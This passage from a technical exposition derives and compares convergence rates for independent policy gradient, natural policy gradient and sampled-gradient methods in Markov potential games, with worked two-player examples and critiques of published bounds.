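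where $\eta>0$ is the step size.

In a Markov potential game, each player's value is the potential $\Phi$ plus a dummy term that depends only on the others' policies. The dummy term's derivative with respect to the player's own policy is zero, so $\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$, and each player's gradient is one block of the potential's gradient. Leonardos and colleagues show that projecting each player's policy separately gives the same result as projecting all of them together. The independent updates of $n$ players are therefore identical to a single projected gradient ascent on $\Phi$, even though no player computes $\Phi$ or sees what the others are doing.

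### Why the steps must be small

Each player's gradient describes what happens if that player alone changes its policy, but all the players change at once. Take the earlier two-player game, in which both receive 1 if they both choose A, 0.5 if they both choose B and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the projected update is

$$p\leftarrow p+\eta\,(0.75q-0.25),\qquad q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(0.75p-0.25),$$

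with both results cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose that $\eta=4$ and the players start at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.1$. They move to $(0,\,0.9)$, then to $(1,0)$, then to $(0,1)$, and from there they swap actions forever. Each player keeps moving to where the other has just been, and their reward falls from 0.24 to zero.

Smaller steps prevent this if the potential is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two policies. Let $\pi$ be the current product policy and $\pi^+$ the next one. Smoothness gives

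$$\Phi(\pi^+)\ge\Phi(\pi)+\langle\nabla\Phi(\pi),\pi^+-\pi\rangle-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\pi^+-\pi\|^2.$$

The middle term is the total first-order gain from the players' separate gradients. The last term bounds how much curvature, including the interaction between the players' moves, can reduce that gain. Because $\pi^+$ is the nearest policy to $\pi+\eta\nabla\Phi(\pi)$, the middle term is at least $\|\pi^+-\pi\|^2/\eta$. With $\eta=1/\beta$, the potential therefore rises by at least $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\pi^+-\pi\|^2$ at every update.

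The two-player game has $\beta=1$, so a step size of 1 is safe. For Markov games with rewards between 0 and 1, *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses $\eta=(1-\gamma)^3/(2\sum_i A_i)$. Because this depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, the method avoids exponential growth in the number of players. The step size is still tiny, at 0.000000025 for ten players with two actions each and $\gamma=0.99$.

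The potential cannot rise forever, because it is bounded. The squared lengths of all the steps add up to at most $2\Delta_\Phi/\beta$, where $\Delta_\Phi$ is the difference between the potential's largest and smallest values. So the steps shrink to zero, and the policies approach the set of stationary points, where following the gradients changes nothing.

### From a stationary point to an equilibrium

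At a stationary point, no player's gradient points towards a better policy. In general, this doesn't guarantee that each player's policy is optimal given the others', since a stationary point may be a minimum or a saddle. Even with the other players fixed, a player's value is not a concave function of its own policy, so a much better policy might in principle exist far from a point where the gradient is zero.

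Gradient domination rules this out. It is an inequality between what a player could really gain and what its gradient predicts:

$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}-V_i^\pi\;\le\;C\,\max_{\tilde\pi_i}\big\langle\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^\pi,\;\tilde\pi_i-\pi_i\big\rangle.$$

The left side is the gain from a best response. The maximum on the right is the largest gain that linear extrapolation from the gradient predicts for any policy. If this maximum is zero, a best response gains nothing, and if this holds for every player, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

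The proof in *Gradient play in stochastic games* starts from the averaged advantage $\bar A_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)-V_i^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the player's current policy in that state. Suppose that player $i$ switches to a best response, and write $\pi'$ for the resulting product policy. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gain through the advantages of the old policy and the visits of the new one:

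$$V_i^{\pi'}-V_i^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a_i).$$

The inner sum is at most the largest advantage in that state. This largest advantage is never negative, because the old policy's own average advantage is zero. Replacing $d^{\pi'}(s)$ by $C\,d^{\pi}(s)$, where $C$ is at least the ratio between them in every state, gives

$$V_i^{\pi'}-V_i^{\pi}\le C\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i(s,a_i).$$

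The quantity multiplying $C$ is the gain the gradient predicts if the player moves all its probability in each state to its best action there.

This proof doesn't use a potential, so the stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria in every Markov game where all policies visit all states. The potential is needed only to ensure that the players reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is also the only stationary point, but simultaneous gradient steps don't lead to it.

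The inequality also covers only one player's deviation at a time. This makes every stationary point a global optimum when there is a single player, but with several players a stationary point is only guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium, so gradient ascent can end at (B,B) in the two-player game.

### Where the mismatch coefficient enters

The constant $C$ is a mismatch coefficient. It compares how often the players visit a state after a deviation with how often they visit it now. Barakat and colleagues define it as

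$$C=\max_i\max_\pi\min_{\pi_i^*}\max_s\frac{d^{(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i})}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $\pi_i^*$ ranges over player $i$'s best responses to $\pi_{-i}$. If there are several best responses, only the one with the smallest ratio counts.

For example, suppose the players spend 0.1% of their discounted time in some state, while one player's best response would raise that share to 50%. A better action in that state then affects the player's gain from switching to the best response 500 times as much as it affects the gradient. The player may therefore have a lot to gain even when the gradient is close to zero. If the current policies never visit the state, the gradient contains no information about it, and a stationary point need not be an equilibrium.

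Starting play in many different states limits the problem. If the starting distribution $\rho$ gives every state some probability, then $d^\pi(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ under every policy, so $C$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s))$. This bound can still be large. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 100,000. The players can also compute their gradients using a broader starting distribution than the one used to evaluate them. The numerator of $C$ then uses the evaluation distribution, and the denominator uses the broader one.

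### Counting the updates

These pieces give a bound on the number of updates. Let $G=\beta\|\pi^+-\pi\|$ be the length of a step divided by the step size $1/\beta$. Because $\pi^+$ is a projection, the old gradient predicts a gain of at most $G$ times the distance to any other policy. The gradient at $\pi^+$ differs from the old one by at most $\beta\|\pi^+-\pi\|$, which is again $G$. Two policies of the same player are at most $\sqrt{2S}$ apart, where $S$ is the number of states. The gradient at $\pi^+$ therefore predicts a gain of at most $2G\sqrt{2S}$ for any one player, and gradient domination turns this into

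$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^+)\le 2\sqrt{2S}\,C\,G.$$

The update also raised the potential by at least $G^2/(2\beta)$. Together,

$$\Phi(\pi^+)-\Phi(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^+)^2}{16\,C^2S\beta}.$$

As long as the gap stays above $\varepsilon$, every update thus raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon^2$. Adding up $T$ updates and using the fact that the total rise is at most $\Delta_\Phi$ shows that the average gap is at most $\varepsilon$ once

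$$T\ge\frac{16\,C^2S\beta\,\Delta_\Phi}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exponent is two because the gap is proportional to the length of a step, while the guaranteed rise in the potential is proportional to the square of that length.

Barakat and colleagues give a bound of $32C^2\beta\Delta_\Phi/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ updates for a class of games that also allows objectives that are not sums of rewards. The bound includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ that is unnecessary in the derivation above. It also leaves out the factor $S$, which comes from the distance between two policies and appears in their analysis of sampled gradients.

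The rate itself dates from 2021, when two groups proved it at about the same time. *Gradient play in stochastic games* needs $64M^2S\sum_iA_i\,\Delta_\Phi/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ updates, which agrees with the derivation above up to a constant. Its coefficient $M$ is the largest ratio of visits between any two policies, so it is at least as large as $C$. Leonardos and colleagues need on the order of $nD^2SA\,\Phi_{\max}/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Their coefficient $D$ compares visits with the starting distribution $\rho$ instead of the current policy's visits:

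$$D=\max_\pi\max_s\frac{d^\pi(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

The two extra powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arise because $C$ can be as large as $D/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem guarantees only that at least one policy reached during learning is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The result extends to weighted potential games. In ordinal potential games, the players still converge, but with no guaranteed rate.

These are worst-case bounds, and their constants are large. For example, if two players with two actions each share a reward between 0 and 1 in a game with ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=10$, then values lie between 0 and 10. The formula derived above gives 1.28 billion updates to bring the average gap down to 1, a tenth of that range. In the one-state game, where $C$, $S$ and $\beta$ all equal 1, it gives 1,600 updates to reach an average gap of 0.1, far more than the players need in practice.

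### A few steps in the two-player game

With a step size of 1 and a start at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.3$, the players reach an exact equilibrium in five updates:

| Update | $p$ | $q$ | Potential | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
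| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 first lowers its probability of A, because player 2 chooses A with a probability below 1/3. Meanwhile, player 2 raises its probability of A, and player 1 then starts raising its own. The potential rises at every update, but the gap falls, rises for two updates and then falls again. A later policy can therefore be further from equilibrium than an earlier one, which is why proofs bound the average gap.

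From $p=q=0.3$, the same method takes the players to (B,B), also in five updates. The mixed equilibrium is at $p=q=1/3$. Each update multiplies $p+q-2/3$ by 1.75 and $p-q$ by 0.25 until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, so the difference between the players shrinks while their sum moves away from 2/3. If $p+q$ starts above 2/3, they end at (A,A), and if it starts below, they end at (B,B). They converge to the mixed equilibrium only if $p+q$ starts at exactly 2/3. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, 7/9 of starts lead to the better equilibrium, (A,A), and 2/9 to the worse one.

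### Which equilibria attract

*Gradient play in stochastic games* extends this picture to Markov games. A strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone is worse off, is always deterministic. The paper proves that in a Markov potential game the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential, so small disturbances don't drive the players away from them. A fully mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses every action in every state, is a saddle point unless the potential is constant. Some nearby policies have a higher potential, and gradient ascent tends to move towards them. This theorem requires the potential to be a discounted sum of some function of states and actions, and it doesn't cover other equilibria, such as those that mix in only some states.

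Near a strict equilibrium, gradient steps arrive exactly, in a finite number of updates, and this holds in every Markov game, with or without a potential. Every player's gradient there favors its equilibrium action, and the projection cuts off any overshoot. Let $\delta$ be the smallest advantage that a player would give up by choosing a wrong action in some state, multiplied by $d^\pi(s)/(1-\gamma)$ for that state. If no player's action probabilities in any state differ from the equilibrium's by more than

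$$\frac{\delta(1-\gamma)^3}{8nS\sum_iA_i}$$

in total, each update reduces the largest such difference by at least $\eta\delta/2$ until it is zero. This guaranteed neighborhood is often much smaller than the true one. For (A,A) in the two-player game, the formula requires both players to choose A with a probability of at least 0.992, while the calculation above shows that $p+q>2/3$ is enough.

The size of $\delta$ still matters in practice. The paper simulates the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a state that records, with some errors, whether both players cooperated in the last round. This game has no potential, but with accurate records and $\gamma=0.95$ it has a strict equilibrium in which players cooperate as long as the state shows cooperation. Each simulated player's initial probability of cooperating in that state is drawn at random between 0.6 and 1. About 48% of runs reach the cooperative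 equilibrium when the error rate is 10%, and about 77% do when it is 1%. With more accurate records, a player loses more reward by betraying, so more starting policies lead to cooperation.

Another simulation in the paper uses the game in which two players choose between social networks. Players who start close to the fully mixed equilibrium move away from it. From random starting points, players reach different strict equilibria with different total rewards, and the Nash gap falls to zero in each case.

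### Removing the visitation weights

The gradient's dependence on $d^\pi(s)$ slows learning in rarely visited states. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) removes the weight, along with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and lets each player follow its averaged Q-values directly:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(\cdot\mid s)=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i^{(t)}(\cdot\mid s)+\eta\,\bar Q_i^{\pi^{(t)}}(s,\cdot)\big).$$

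Players now update at the same pace in every state, whatever the starting distribution. But the direction is no longer the potential's gradient, so the smoothness argument fails. The replacement proof writes the change in the potential as the sum of what each player would have gained alone, plus cross terms for pairs of players who move together. It then bounds the cross terms in two ways, which require different step sizes and give different results:

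$$\frac{\tilde\kappa^2A^2n^2\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\min(D,S)^4An\,\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\tilde\kappa$ is a mismatch coefficient that compares each policy's state visits with the reference distribution that makes the worst ratio smallest. It therefore never exceeds $D$, and it is at most the number of states $S$ because a uniform reference keeps every ratio at or below $S$.

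Neither bound has a separate factor of $S$, so both can remain finite in games with infinitely many states. For example, if actions don't affect the next state and play starts from the long-run distribution of states, then $D=1$ however many states there are. However, ignoring constants and assuming $D$ is no larger than $S$, the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ bound is smaller than Leonardos and colleagues' bound only when $S$ exceeds $D^2/(1-\gamma)$. With $D=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $S$ must exceed 10,000.

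When all players share the same reward, the paper combines the better features of both bounds. Only about $\tilde\kappa An/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ updates are then needed, and the mismatch coefficient is no longer squared. The paper left open whether this is possible for all Markov potential games. Etesami has since removed the mismatch coefficient in a setting with sampled rewards, but the guarantee has an error floor that depends partly on how strongly one player's action can change the transitions.

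All these methods assume that the players know they are in a potential game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same updates can drive the policies away from equilibrium. The 2022 paper also analyses a two-player algorithm in which each player takes two gradient steps per update and uses a slowly changing estimate of the Q-values. It converges both in zero-sum games and in games with a shared reward, and the players need not know which kind they are playing. The average gap falls as $T^{-1/6}$, so the guarantee requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ updates instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

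### Natural policy gradient

Instead of adding to its probabilities, a player can multiply them. In the softmax parametrisation, player $i$ keeps a number $\theta_{i,s,a}$ for every state and action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_{i,s,a}}$. An ordinary gradient step on these numbers is slow, because each entry includes both $d^\pi(s)$ and the action's current probability. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much the policy changes, not how much the parameters change. The two factors cancel, leaving

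$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{(t)}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar A_i^{(t)}(s,a)\Big).$$

Each update multiplies the probability of every action by a factor, raising it for actions that are better than the player's current average and lowering it for the others. This is the multiplicative weights rule, long familiar from one-step games.

Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* that the final policies converge to an equilibrium. The natural gradient corrects the ordinary gradient using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters. Because the players randomize independently, the matrix for all players together splits into one block per player, so their separate natural gradients again add up to a single ascent on the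 potential. If the step size $\eta$ is below $(1-\gamma)^3/(27n^2A^2M)$, the potential never falls. Much larger steps are risky because multiplicative weights can behave chaotically even in one-step potential games.

A rising potential does not by itself guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. The update multiplies each action's probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero, and every deterministic policy is a fixed point whether or not it is an equilibrium. Starting with all probabilities positive solves this problem. If the policies converged to a point where some unused action was better than the player's average, that action's probability would eventually grow at every update, so it could not tend to zero.

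The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* notes that this kind of convergence proof applies only to fixed points that are isolated from one another. In Fox and colleagues' experiments on routing and congestion games, natural gradient converged faster than ordinary gradient.

### How small probabilities slow learning

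Natural gradient updates probabilities by multiplication, so it is slow when a good action starts with a very small probability. In the two-player game, suppose player 1 chooses A with probability one in a million and player 2 chooses B with the same probability. Player 1 would gain almost 1 by switching to A. Projected gradient with a step size of 1 reaches (A,A) in three updates. Natural gradient with a step size of 0.354 needs about 39 updates just to raise player 1's probability of A to one half, and the Nash gap stays close to 1 for most of that time.

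The bounds express this through a constant $c$, the smallest total probability that any player gives to its currently best actions at any update during the run (and, in a Markov game, in any state). This constant depends on the starting policies and on how learning proceeds, so the players cannot know it in advance, and no positive lower bound on it holds for all games and starting policies.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play in Markov Potential Games*, a 2022 paper by Runyu Zhang, Jincheng Mei and colleagues, established convergence rates that depend on $c$. As a remedy, it also proposed adding to each player's objective a small multiple $\lambda$ of the logarithms of its action probabilities. This log barrier falls steeply as any probability approaches zero, so the players keep all their actions in use, but it also shifts the point to which they converge.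 According to *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), the players approach a neighborhood of an equilibrium at a rate of $1/(\lambda T)$, and the size of that neighborhood is proportional to $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1/\sqrt T$ balances the two errors and gives an average gap of order $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching an average gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates.

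Sun and colleagues compare the rates as follows, after adjusting some of the published results to make them comparable. $M$ is a mismatch coefficient, and $\delta^*$ is a payoff difference that they introduce in their own result.

| Update rule | Order of updates for an average gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | $nAM^2/((1-\gamma)^4c^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Softmax gradient with log barrier | $nA^2M^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
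| Natural gradient | $nM/((1-\gamma)^3c\,\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Natural gradient with log barrier | $nAM^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Natural gradient with a suboptimality gap | $\sqrt n\,M/((1-\gamma)^2c\,\delta^*\varepsilon)$ |

For natural gradient, the barrier replaces $1/c$ in the bound with $AM/(1-\gamma)$. By these bounds, the barrier helps only when $c$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(AM)$, which is 0.0005 for two actions, $M=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

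The bounds may exaggerate the effect of $c$. In the example above, the delay grows with $\ln(1/c)$, so reducing the starting probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the delay, whereas a bound proportional to $1/c$ grows a millionfold. However, Sun and colleagues note that softmax policy gradient takes exponential time in some single-player problems, and argue that natural gradient can be similarly slow in games, because a player's own correction cannot cancel the effect of the other players' action probabilities.

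### A faster rate when one action is clearly best

With a single player, natural gradient needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates. *Gradient play in stochastic games* concluded that this rate is lost with several players. Sun and colleagues recover it for games in which the best action remains clearly better than the next best.

Their proof for one-step games compares a natural gradient step with a full best response. Suppose that a player has two actions, gives probability $c$ to the better one, and would receive $\delta$ more from it. Switching completely would gain $(1-c)\delta$. After one multiplicative update, the fraction of this gain that the player has achieved is

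$$1-\frac{1}{c\,(e^{\eta\delta}-1)+1}.$$

With $c=0.3$, $\delta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.354$, the player achieves about 5.5% of the possible gain in one update, compared with about 0.02% if $c=0.001$ instead. Sun and colleagues prove that the same expression is a lower bound with more players and more actions, if $c$ and $\delta$ are their smallest values during the run. They also prove that if $\eta<1/\sqrt n$, the potential rises by at least $1-\eta\sqrt n$ times the sum of the players' separate gains.

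Each update therefore raises the potential by at least a fixed fraction of the Nash gap. In the analysis of projected gradient, the rise was at least a multiple of the gap's square. This difference turns $1/\varepsilon^2$ into $1/\varepsilon$. With $\eta=1/(2\sqrt n)$ and a potential between 0 and $\phi_{\max}$, the average gap after $T$ updates is at most

$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{T}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta}\Big).$$

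The weak point is the suboptimality gap $\delta$, the smallest difference between a player's best payoff and its next best distinct payoff, over all players and all updates so far. When a player's ranking of its actions reverses, this difference passes through zero, and $\delta$ becomes tiny if an update lands near that point. In the earlier run from $p=0.5$ and $q=0.3$, player 1's payoff difference is only 0.05 at the start, and its preferred action changes from B to A after one update.

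For Markov games, Sun and colleagues use $\delta^*$, the long-run difference after such reversals end. The $1/\varepsilon$ rate then applies only after a finite number of initial updates, which depends on the game. Ignoring constants and this initial phase, their bound improves on the earlier one for natural gradient when $\delta^*$ exceeds $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\sqrt n$. This requirement is mild at high accuracy. For example, with sixteen players, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, any difference above 0.00025 is enough. Etesami's 2026 literature review lists no faster rate for exact policy evaluation.

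The bound also grows with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, so having 100 times as many players makes it only ten times larger if the other constants stay the same. Etesami credits Alatur and colleagues (2024) with a related improvement for policy mirror descent, in which each player maximises its expected averaged Q-value minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. A squared-distance penalty gives the projected Q-value update described earlier. Replacing it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between new and old probabilities, gives the multiplicative update. Alatur and colleagues show that using this divergence can improve the dependence on the number of players.

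## Learning from played episodes

Players rarely know their exact gradients, but they can estimate them by keeping all policies fixed for one or more episodes and recording their own rewards. On average, their independent updates still follow the potential's gradient, so they approach an equilibrium. Exact gradients require on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, while the known bounds for estimated gradients range from $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ to $\varepsilon^{-7}$ episodes. Much of the increase comes from exploration, because a player learns about an action only by taking it, even if it looks bad.

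### One round of learning

In the sampled version of policy gradient that Leonardos and colleagues analyse, each round consists of one episode and one update:

1. Every player fixes its policy. Play starts in a state drawn from $\rho$ and continues after each step with probability $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an episode lasts 100 steps on average.
2. Each player adds up its own rewards without discounting them. The random ending takes the place of discounting, since play reaches a reward $t$ steps ahead with probability $\gamma^t$.
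3. For each step of the episode, the player divides this total by the probability with which it chose its action, and adds the result to the gradient entry for that state and action.
4. The player takes a small step along the estimated gradient and projects the result back onto the set of policies.
5. It mixes in some uniform exploration. With probability $\alpha$ it will pick an action at random, and otherwise it will follow the policy from step 4.

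The division in step 3 corrects for how often each action is chosen. An action with a probability of 1% is chosen on average in one visit in a hundred, so each occurrence has to count a hundred times as much. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single episode can be far off.

The players exchange no messages while learning, but they need a common schedule because every episode must start and end at the same time for all of them.

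*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* uses a different round, in which players estimate averaged Q-values from a batch of $K$ episodes. In each episode, every player draws two random lengths of time. The player waits for the first length, records the current state and its own action, then sums its rewards over the second length. This sum is an unbiased estimate of the averaged Q-value for that state and action. The episode ends when the last player finishes. After $K$ episodes, each player fits its Q-values to its $K$ data points and takes one projected step.

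### Noise grows as exploration shrinks

The earlier two-player game, in which both players receive 1 for (A,A) and 0.5 for (B,B), shows the problem. Suppose player 2 chooses A half the time, so A is worth 0.5 to player 1 on average. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 chooses A. In each episode, player 1 estimates the value of A as its reward divided by $p$ if it chose A, and as zero otherwise. If $p=0.5$, the variance of one estimate is 0.75, and player 1 needs to average 75 episodes for a standard error of 0.1. If $p=0.01$, the variance is 49.75, and player 1 needs 4,975 episodes.

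Exploration prevents these probabilities from becoming too small. A player with $A_i$ actions now takes each of them with a probability of at least $\alpha/A_i$. Leonardos and colleagues show that the expected squared length of a player's gradient estimate is then at most

$$\frac{24A^2}{\alpha(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has.

But exploration keeps the players away from equilibrium. If both players settle on A with $\alpha=0.1$, each chooses A with probability 0.95 and expects a reward of 0.904. A player who stopped exploring would get 0.95, so the Nash gap is 0.046. With $\alpha=0.01$, the gap is 0.005. To reach a small $\varepsilon$, the players must therefore explore less, which makes their estimates noisier.

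### The first bound

Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes are enough, with one episode per update. The exponent follows from a short calculation that leaves out all other constants. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $T$ the number of updates. For at least one of the policies along the way, the expected squared length of the remaining gradient step, in suitable units, is at most of order

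$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

The first term reflects that the potential can only rise so far, and the second is the effect of noise. The Nash gap is proportional to the length of the step, so both terms have to be about $\varepsilon^2$. The noise term then requires $\eta=\alpha\varepsilon^2$, and the first term requires

$$T=\frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{\alpha\varepsilon^4}.$$

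If the noise did not depend on exploration, the sample complexity would scale as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, the same exponent Barakat and colleagues obtain with a simulator. Leonardos and colleagues choose $\alpha=\varepsilon^2$, which raises it to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. They need such a small $\alpha$ because their proof bounds the effect of exploration on the gradient by $\sqrt{n\alpha A}$ for $n$ players. In the two-player example, however, the gap is roughly proportional to $\alpha$. If that held in general, $\alpha=\varepsilon$ would be small enough, and the same calculation would give $\varepsilon^{-5}$.

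The full bound is $48(1-\gamma)A\,\Phi_{\max}D^4S^2/(\gamma^3\varepsilon^6)$, where $D$ is the mismatch coefficient relative to the starting distribution. The bound's dependence on $\gamma$ is not credible, because the factor $1-\gamma$ in the numerator would make learning faster as the horizon grows. The proof mistakenly compares the length of a policy step with a threshold that applies to the length divided by the step size. Correcting this leaves the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ dependence unchanged but makes the bound grow with a high power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

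The theorem guarantees only that some policy produced during training is an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation. Guaranteeing this with probability $1-\delta$ takes $\delta^{-4}$ times as many episodes, or 160,000 times as many for $\delta=0.05$. Leonardos and colleagues note that the dependence on $\delta$ should ideally be logarithmic, and that averaging several episodes per update would make this possible.

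### The bookkeeping for ε⁻⁵

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* reduced the exponent to five in 2022. The theorem also covers games with too many states for a table of Q-values. It assumes that each player has a list of $F$ features for every state and own action, and that its averaged Q-value is always a weighted sum of these features:

$$\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{F}w_{i,j}^\pi\,\phi_{i,j}(s,a_i).$$

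The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the weight vectors have length at most $W$. The player only has to estimate the $F$ weights. Since the features depend only on the state and the player's own action, the player doesn't need to observe anyone else's actions. But the assumption is strong, because the same features must work for every product policy, however the other players behave.

With $K$ episodes per update, regression estimates the Q-values with a mean squared error of order

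$$e=\frac{FW^2}{(1-\gamma)^2K}.$$

The proof then bounds the expected Nash regret, up to constants, by three terms:

$$\frac{D^2\sqrt{An\Delta_\Phi}}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T}+\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{An\,e}{\xi}}+\frac{\xi W}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability of exploring and $\Delta_\Phi$ is the range of the potential. The first term is the error that remains after $T$ updates with exact Q-values. The second term comes from estimation. The regression error is measured on the actions that players take, so an action with a probability of only $\xi/A$ contributes little to $e$ even if its estimate is poor. Its squared error can be $A/\xi$ times as large as $e$. $D$ appears because the estimates may also be poor in rarely visited states that a best response would visit often. The third term is the direct loss from exploration, which is proportional to $\xi$.

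More exploration reduces the second term and increases the third. They are equal when

$$\xi=\Big(\frac{D^2An\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2W^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Both are then proportional to $e^{1/3}$, and hence to $K^{-1/3}$. Substituting the regression error gives

$$\frac{D^2\sqrt{An\Delta_\Phi}}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T}+\frac{W(D^2AnF)^{1/3}}{(1-\gamma)^{7/3}K^{1/3}}.$$

Setting each term to $\varepsilon$ and ignoring constants gives the number of updates and the batch size:

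$$T=\frac{D^4An\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2},\qquad K=\frac{D^2AnFW^3}{(1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^3}.$$

The product is the total number of episodes:

$$TK=\frac{D^6A^2n^2FW^3\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^{13}\varepsilon^5}.$$

Two of the five powers of $1/\varepsilon$ come from the number of updates. Two more come from averaging out noise, since halving a standard error takes four times as many samples. The fifth comes from exploration, because $\xi$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires four times as many updates, each with a batch eight times as large, or 32 times as many episodes in total.

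The constants are very large. Take two players with two actions each, two equally likely starting states, $\gamma=0.9$ and one feature for each state and action. Then $F=4$, $D$ is at most 2 and $W$ is at most 20. If the potential has a range of 10, the formula gives $6.4\times10^8$ updates with $5.1\times10^{12}$ episodes each to bring the average gap down to 1, a tenth of the possible range of values. The theorem shows that the number of episodes needed is polynomial, but it doesn't help in choosing a batch size in practice.

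### What the features and the step size change

A finite game always satisfies the assumption on features, because each state-action pair can have its own feature. In that case $F=SA$ and $W$ can be as large as $\sqrt{SA}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound on episodes grows as $S^{2.5}$. The bound avoids explicit dependence on the number of states only if a small set of features works for all policies.

The theorem also requires $D$ to be finite, which for a finite game means that $\rho$ gives positive probability to every state the players can reach. The regression analysis further assumes that the features vary in all directions over the states and actions that the players sample. With one feature per state and action, this means that every pair is sampled with positive probability.

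A second choice of step size reduces the dependence on coverage but increases the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$. The number of updates then grows as $D^2\varepsilon^{-4}$ instead of $D^4\varepsilon^{-2}$. The batch size stays the same, so the total number of episodes is of order $D^4\varepsilon^{-7}$ instead of $D^6\varepsilon^{-5}$. If the other constants are equal, the second choice is better only when $D$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, for example, above 100 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. When all players share the same reward, this trade-off doesn't arise, and about $D^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ episodes are enough.

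With exact Q-values, the bounds use coefficients that never exceed the number of states, even if the starting distribution is poor, but the sampled bounds use $D$ itself, which has no such limit. If a state has a starting probability of one in a million and some policy spends half its time there, $D$ is at least 500,000.

### Reusing earlier episodes

In the methods so far, the players discard their data after each update. But if a policy changes only slightly, its new gradient is close to the old one, so earlier episodes still contain useful information.

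Mao, Başar and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ episodes. They use momentum-based variance reduction, in which each player keeps a running estimate of its gradient. Each new episode provides a fresh estimate at the current policy and helps correct the running estimate for the latest change of policy. In ordinary optimisation with noise of a fixed size, this reduces the number of samples from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The exponent is higher in games because less exploration again means more noise. The bound applies to episodes of a fixed length and is also polynomial in a mismatch coefficient. It guarantees that some policy reached during learning is close to equilibrium.

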